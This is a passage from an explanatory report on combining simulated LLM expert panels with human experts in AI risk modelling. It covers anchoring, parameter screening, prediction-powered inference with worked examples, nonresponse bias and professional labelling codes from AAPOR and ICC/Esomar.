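Even a simulation that found every danger might lack the standing to advise a government. People on a real panel can answer follow-up questions, change their minds and face criticism if their advice turns out badly. They can also object to the question. In the MIT Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues grouped suppliers of data with suppliers of computing power as "infrastructure providers". Experts pointed out in written comments that the two have different responsibilities and vulnerabilities.

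Barnett and colleagues' study makes it possible to test these arguments on a real set of AI policies. Members of the public had suggested measures against the three media harms and rated how much they wanted each one. The researchers, who included specialists in law, policy and journalism, estimated the costs. A language model rewrote each story as if a set of measures were in force, and o3-mini rated how much less harmful the new version was. A search program then looked for the sets of measures with the highest score:

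$$F=\alpha M-\beta C+\gamma D$$

Here $M$ is the reduction in perceived harm, $C$ the cost, $D$ the public's support, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ the importance given to each.

When only harm reduction counted, one of the best sets of measures against sensationalism contained 12. The researchers considered four of them unworkable, including a law against using AI to misrepresent facts. A legislator could ask a supporter of that law whether it would cover satire. The supporter might drop the idea, suggest a narrower law or explain why satire should be included, any of which would be useful. A simulated supporter could also answer, but the agents in Jang and colleagues' experiments often switched sides without hearing anyone else's arguments, so the legislator would learn little about whether the public would accept the change.

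The researchers can still be held responsible for the results. They judged a measure unworkable if any one of them thought so, and a critic could challenge them on that. But the critic would then be arguing with the people who designed the simulation, and the exercise would have only as much authority as they do.

Defenders of simulation can reply that it is easier to audit than a committee. Barnett and colleagues publish their weights and code, so anyone can see how much the result depends on a value judgement. The program recommended only one or two measures with equal weights, but 44% of those available when all the weight was on harm reduction. Publishing the weights is an advantage of the method, because human committees seldom state how much public support would make up for a higher cost.

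Auditing the weights doesn't establish that the measures would work, though. Barnett and colleagues stress that $M$ is the reduction in harm that people would perceive in a story. They also tested two Claude models, which gave lower ratings than o3-mini but similar reductions. This makes the ranking more robust, but all three models could still be wrong in the same way about how well a labelling rule works.

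Simulation can also represent people who are absent from a deliberation. Zhou and colleagues start with a few obvious stakeholders in a product and have the model name others who affect the product or are affected by it. For companion chatbots, this process added a parent, whose worry about unhealthy dependence scored highest for novelty, although researchers had already written about that harm. If a government were considering an age limit for these chatbots, the simulated parent's worry would be a good reason to consult real parents. The simulation couldn't show how many parents would support the limit, or which of them rely on a chatbot to keep a lonely child company.

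The argument for simulated representatives is stronger for people whom nobody can consult, such as future generations. A simulated representative may be no less accurate than a human one, since both rely on guesswork. The human has the advantage that opponents can ask who chose that person and what he or she stands to gain, whereas with a simulation they would have to ask those questions about whoever wrote the persona.

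Policymakers might reject simulated advice even when it is good. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* surveyed 167 specialists in 55 countries who help organisations prepare for the future. They valued AI mainly for saving time, and many doubted the quality and trustworthiness of its output. The survey covered AI-generated content in general, so it is only indirect evidence about simulated panels.

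Too much trust could do more damage. Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University told Karpas that political leaders may get their idea of public opinion from AI and repeat it to the public, whose views then form around that artificial picture. Giarimpampa and colleagues likewise warn against treating the answers of their simulated security staff as an expert consensus. If a minister announced that experts saw no need for an AI licensing law, and those experts were simulated, real researchers who disagreed might think they were almost alone and keep quiet.

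## Using human and simulated panels together

An organiser who can pay for only a few hours of experts' time can use a simulated panel to decide how to use them. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) consider simulated respondents the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They also suspect that simulated answers are less accurate for groups that cost more to reach. If so, simulation will be least reliable for specialists in AI or biosecurity, where it would save the most money. That is a reason to look for designs that save some of the experts' time but still have them answer the important questions.

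### Piloting the questions

Researchers can test a questionnaire on a simulated panel before any expert sees it. Rothschild and colleagues think this can reveal ambiguous wording and follow-up questions that appear when they shouldn't. A pilot might catch a problem like the one with the ransom question that Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels misread, because the personas split over which figure to start from.

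Models may also be fairly good at predicting the effect of changing what people read. Anthis and colleagues describe a test by Hewitt and colleagues on 70 experiments with representative American samples, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects after an adjustment for measurement error. The participants weren't experts, and a model can predict the difference between two groups correctly while being wrong about both by the same amount. But the difference is often all that matters in a pilot. An organiser could try several versions of an extinction question on a simulated panel and drop any wording that shifts the answers for no good reason.

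The main danger of a simulated pilot is that it will miss a fault only people would notice. For example, it would probably not have predicted Thomas Dietterich's objection to the survey of AI researchers. Two or three real experts should therefore still read the draft and say what they think each question means.

An organiser could also reword a question until the personas agree, and so remove a real disagreement along with the ambiguity. To avoid this, the organiser should read the personas' written reasons and reword the question only if the reasons show that the personas understood it differently.

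### A simulated expert to argue with

Some organisers may want to give a human panel a simulated estimate, with reasons, to criticise. This could save time at the start of a discussion, and people may criticise a machine's argument more freely than a senior colleague's.

However, seethe simulated estimate may pull the experts' answers towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Suppose three experts would privately put a risk at 2%, 10% and 50%, and each moves 30% of the way towards a simulated estimate of 10%. Their answers become 4.4%, 10% and 38%. The most worried expert moves furthest, so the average falls from 20.7% to 17.5%. The spread shrinks by 30%, and would do so whatever estimate the experts had seen.

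The private first round of the IDEA protocol mostly solves this problem. After that round, the organiser can show the experts the simulated arguments without the numbers. Two simulated experts who argue for opposite conclusions would be safer than one, since a single one based on a model's default answer will usually defend a middle position. If the panel is large enough, the organiser could show the arguments to a random half of the experts and compare how much each half changes its estimates.

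### Giving people the questions that matter most

In a risk model with many parameters, a few usually account for most of the uncertainty. Human experts could estimate those and a simulated panel the rest. If a model multiplies independent parameters, and experts typically disagree about parameter $i$ by a factor of $k_i$, that parameter's share of the uncertainty in the total (measured on a logarithmic scale) is roughly

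$$\frac{(\ln k_i)^2}{\sum_j(\ln k_j)^2}$$

Suppose experts disagree by a factor of 3 about both the number of criminal groups and the number of attacks per group, by a factor of 1.5 about the damage, and by a factor of 1.3 about the chance of success. The two counts then account for 91% of the uncertainty. If SaferAI's experts had estimated only those counts, each would have made 10 estimates instead of 50. Leaving the other estimates to the simulated panel would also have suited it, because it came much closer to the human panel on probabilities than on quantities.

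It is hard to know which parameters matter before asking people about them. A simulated panel's ranges will probably be too narrow, which could make a crucial parameter look minor. Comparing estimates from different base models is a better way to screen parameters. GPT-5.1 estimated 27 ransomware groups and Opus 4.1 estimated 175, a gap that should be enough to send that question to humans. It also makes sense for people to estimate a few randomly chosen "minor" parameters, in case every base model is confidently wrong about one of them.

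Another drawback of mixing sources is that it can break links between estimates of different parameters. SaferAI's calculation preserves any such link when both estimates come from the same expert, but not when one comes from a person and the other from a simulation.

### Rerunning the panel when evidence changes

Jackson and colleagues argue that AI risk models need institutions able to maintain and update them. Between meetings of the human experts, a simulated panel can estimate how much new evidence should change their old estimate. If people estimated 400 criminal groups, and the simulated estimate has since risen from 200 to 260, the updated figure is

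$$400\times\frac{260}{200}=520$$

This works if the simulated panel's estimates are wrong by the same factor both times, but not if they shift too much in response to new evidence, as the GPT-5.1 panel's may have done with the new ice-sheet measurements.

The update also requires the same base model for both runs, but developers retire old models. Running the old evidence through a new model doesn't fully solve this, because the new model may have learned about later events in training, and its "before" estimate would then partly reflect them. Rothschild and colleagues recommend that long-running projects periodically process a fixed set of reference data to separate changes in the model from changes in the world.

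A more cautious design uses the reruns only to signal when to reconvene the human experts. The organiser decides in advance how large a shift in the simulated estimate will trigger a meeting, say 25%. False alarms waste some of the experts' time, and the design can miss a development that would have alarmed people but does not shift the simulated estimate enough, so the human panel should also meet on fixed dates.

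### Reviewing implausible values

The option that requires the least human involvement is to have one expert read the simulated estimates and object to any that look wrong, as SaferAI did for its eight scenarios without a human panel. The reviewer sees the simulated number first, so anchoring is a problem here too. SaferAI's reviewer only partly corrected one of the planted errors.

Planting errors on a larger scale is a good idea because it measures how much a review misses. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, they have probably missed about 30% of the real errors of similar size. The reviewer could also estimate a random tenth of the parameters without seeing the simulated values. A program can do the purely logical checks, such as finding cases where a more capable AI system is estimated to give criminals less help.

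A reviewer who looks for implausible values will mostly find extreme ones. Some will be mistakes, but others may be the only sign of a minority view in a panel that already has too few minority views. Marking a value and explaining the objection is safer than deleting the value, because readers can then see the total with and without it.

### Correcting a simulated average with real answers

All these designs require someone to judge when to trust the simulation. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference relies instead on a random sample of people. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) explains how to apply it to social surveys.

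Suppose a team has a list of 5,000 AI researchers and a short profile of each. It simulates every researcher's estimate of extinction risk, and the simulated answers average 10%. The team then surveys 50 of the researchers, chosen at random. Their real answers average 16%, while the simulated answers for the same 50 people average 10.5%. The simulation was 5.5 points too low for this group, so the team adds 5.5 points to the overall 10% and reports 15.5%.

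In symbols, with $f$ for a simulated answer, $y$ for a real one, $N$ people on the list and $n$ in the sample,

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i)$$

The simulation can be badly biased without biasing the result, because the second term measures and removes the bias. The corrected figure is half a point below the 50 people's average because, judging by the simulation, they were slightly more worried than the list as a whole.

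The benefit is a smaller margin of error, and its size depends on how well the simulation predicts which people will give higher answers than others. Suppose the real answers have a standard deviation of 23 points and the simulated ones 4.6, the same figures as for the researchers and the language models on the extinction question. Suppose also that the correlation between a person's answer and its simulation is 0.2. That is about the average in a set of 19 studies of digital twins that Suchecki and Florès cite. The variance of the gap between real and simulated answers is then

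$$23^2+4.6^2-2\times0.2\times23\times4.6\approx508$$

The variance of the real answers alone is $23^2$, or 529. If the list is long enough for the first term's error to be negligible, combining the 50 people's answers with the simulated ones is as precise as using real answers alone from about 52 people ($50\times529/508$).

So the simulation adds the equivalent of two participants, who would have cost $100 at the $50 that Grace and colleagues offered each researcher. Two more cybersecurity specialists would be harder to recruit, since SaferAI had to approach about five for each one who took part, but the saving would still be small.

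The correction can also make an estimate worse. If the simulated answers had a realistic standard deviation of 23 points and the correlation were still 0.2, the variance of the gap would be 846, and the 50 people would be worth only 31. The solution is to give the simulation less weight:

$$\hat{\mu}=\bar{y}+w\left(\bar{f}_{\text{list}}-\bar{f}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

With a long list, the best weight is $w=r\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, where $r$ is the correlation between the real and simulated answers and $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ are their standard deviations. This weight is 1 in the first example and 0.2 in the second, and using it gives 52 in both. An analyst who adds random variation to make a simulated crowd look realistic should therefore keep the original best guesses and use them for the correction.

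With the best weight, $n$ people are worth at most $n/(1-r^2)$. Doubling the sample requires $r^2=0.5$, a correlation of about 0.71.

| Simulated answers | Correlation with the person's own answer | What 50 people are worth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twins in 19 studies | 0.20 | 52 |
| Gemini on European attitudes (Suchecki and Florès) | 0.28 | 54 |
| GPT-5-mini on self-rated health (Wei and Zhu) | 0.44 | 62 |
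| Finance chiefs' optimism, using their earlier answers (Graham and colleagues) | 0.61 | 80 |
| Needed to double the sample | 0.71 | 100 |

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. When used to estimate average answers, the best language model increased the effective sample size by 2.6% for health questions and 2.8% for opinion questions. Ordinary statistical learning models trained on earlier years of the same surveys increased it by 12.2% for health and 7.5% for opinions.

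Language models may compare better with statistical methods in expert surveys, which seldom have thousands of past answers to learn from. In predicting self-rated health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a statistical method trained on roughly 1,000 people, and clearly better than one trained on 100. For a new question about AI risk, a language model may be the best predictor available, even if the gain is only a few per cent.

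A team with several questions can also use the gap between real and simulated answers to decide how many human answers to collect for each. The combined variance of the corrected averages is lowest when the number of human answers to each question is proportional to the standard deviation of its gap. If the standard deviation is 20 points for one question and 5 for another, 80 of every 100 human answers should go to the first. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the team must divide its budget before anyone has answered.

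### When the correction fails

The method needs a simulation of each person in the human sample, made with the same base model, prompt and kind of profile as the simulations of everyone else on the list. Five invented personas don't qualify, because the method subtracts each person's simulated answer from their real one. The team can use the same human answers to improve the simulation and to measure its errors only if it keeps the two uses separate for each person. Otherwise the errors will look too small.

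The sample also has to be large enough. Wei and Zhu warn that very small samples make the correction unstable and its margin of error unreliable. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal minimum, because the number depends on factors such as the response rate, how much the answers vary and which subgroup the analyst cares about. SaferAI's nine experts would almost certainly be too few.

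Most importantly, the people who answer have to be a random sample of the list, or the team has to know how to weight their answers to represent the whole list. Low response breaks this assumption. In an invented example, a team invites everyone on its list and 15% reply, the same rate as in Grace and colleagues' survey. Those who reply put the risk at 16% on average and those who don't would have put it at 8%, so the average for the whole list is 9.2%. The simulation gives an average of 10% for both groups. That is 6 points too low for those who replied, so the correction adds 6 points to everyone's simulated answer, which gives an estimate of 16%.

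The correction made a nearly accurate simulation badly wrong, and the margin of error wouldn't reveal this. The simulation could remove some of the bias if the profiles contained whatever makes worried people more likely to reply, but Dietterich's reason for refusing wouldn't appear in a list of publications. A team would do better to choose 100 people at random and spend its money persuading nearly all of them to answer than to email thousands and accept whoever replies.

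The correction also estimates only what experts would say on average. If they are all wrong about how soon AI will pass a virology test, the corrected figure will be wrong too. An analyst could try to correct a simulated panel against known outcomes instead, but questions about quantities that can't be observed directly never have known outcomes, so the questions that do can't be a random sample of all the ones that matter.

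The formula also does little to make up for minority views missing from the simulated panel. To estimate the share of researchers who put the risk of extinction at 50% or more, the team can count each real and simulated answer as 1 if it reaches 50% and 0 otherwise. If no simulated researcher gives such an answer, every $f$ is 0 and the formula correctly returns the share in the human sample, but the simulation adds nothing to the estimate.

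### Checking and reporting a mixed panel

Survey researchers classify errors by source, such as who is on the list, who replies and how people understand the question. *Total simulated survey error*, by Sen and colleagues (2026), applies this approach to simulations. According to Suchecki and Florès, its test on voting in the 2024 American election found that adding attitudes such as party loyalty to the personas improved the results most consistently. This suggests that, in a persona of an AI expert, the person's views on the pace of AI progress would be more useful than a job title. But a persona that already includes the opinion the survey asks about would give an accurate answer without predicting anything.

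Rothschild and colleagues propose four criteria for judging any use of AI in a survey. Validity is whether the model is doing the intended task, and performance is how well it does that task. Sensitivity is how much the results change with the prompt or base model, and reliability is whether the results stay the same when nothing has changed. A protocol for simulated panels on AI risk could apply these criteria.

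1. **Fix the purpose and the test in advance.** The team writes down whether it is estimating experts' opinions or a quantity, how close the simulation has to come, and which simple method it has to beat, such as repeating the last survey's result.
2. **Use several base models.** The team runs each one about ten times and reports them separately. Giarimpampa and colleagues chose ten because earlier work found that most of the gain in stability comes within the first five to ten runs.
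3. **Publish the first round.** The report gives the spread of answers before any mediation, next to the final spread.
4. **Hold out some humans.** A random group of experts answers before seeing any simulated results, and the team doesn't use their answers to adjust the prompts.
5. **Check the tails separately.** The team compares the shares of real and simulated answers beyond limits it set beforehand, such as below 1% and above 50%.
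6. **Check minority positions by name.** The team lists views that a faithful panel should contain, such as that governments should halt the most advanced projects, that extinction risk is negligible, or that the question makes no sense. People who hold each view then judge whether the simulation argues for it as they would, and whether it survives in the final summary.

The fifth step needs more people than checking an average does. If 5% of a field holds a view, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including nobody who holds it ($0.95^{20}$). It takes 59 people to bring that chance below 5%. A team that can't recruit that many could interview known holders of the view for the sixth step, but those interviews wouldn't show how common the view is.

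Professional bodies have gone furthest on labelling. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June 2026, now states that simulated respondents are not participants, and that researchers must identify any AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion. Researchers should not describe AI-generated data as a "poll", a "survey" or anything similar. They must also report how they generated the answers, how many humans responded, and at which steps people checked the AI's output.

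The market research industry has similar rules. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and Esomar, an association of researchers, revised their joint code in 2025. The code is mandatory for Esomar's members, and more than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise it (ICC, 2025). Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026* explains that researchers must disclose the role of AI and the extent of human oversight, and must tell the public if they used synthetic data.

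These rules may not cover simulated expert panels. AAPOR's definition of survey research is broad enough to include a survey of AI researchers, but a simulated Delphi that estimates the number of ransomware gangs isn't obviously a study of anyone's opinion. The code also doesn't mention terms such as "expert panel" or "Delphi", which could mislead a minister at least as easily as "poll". Most people who build AI risk models probably don't belong to these associations, so a regulator or journal that wants such labels would have to require them.

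The number of simulated experts should be kept out of headlines, and Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting it at all because it depends on technical details and indicates little about quality. For yes-or-no questions, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) estimates how many real respondents the model's answers are equivalent to, which is a more meaningful figure.

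For studies that others may want to reproduce, Rothschild and colleagues also recommend publishing the model version, dates of use, settings and prompts. Some prompts about AI risk may describe an attack in too much detail to publish. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure for risk models, which could let independent auditors read prompts withheld from the public.

A risk model that mixes human and simulated estimates needs a label giving the source of each parameter, because a reader who sees only "estimated by experts and AI" can't tell which of them supplied the number that most affects the result. In the ransomware model, the label for the number of criminal groups might be "median of 30 specialists, first round, before they saw any AI estimates", and the label for the chance of gaining administrator rights might be "simulated with two base models, not checked by a human".
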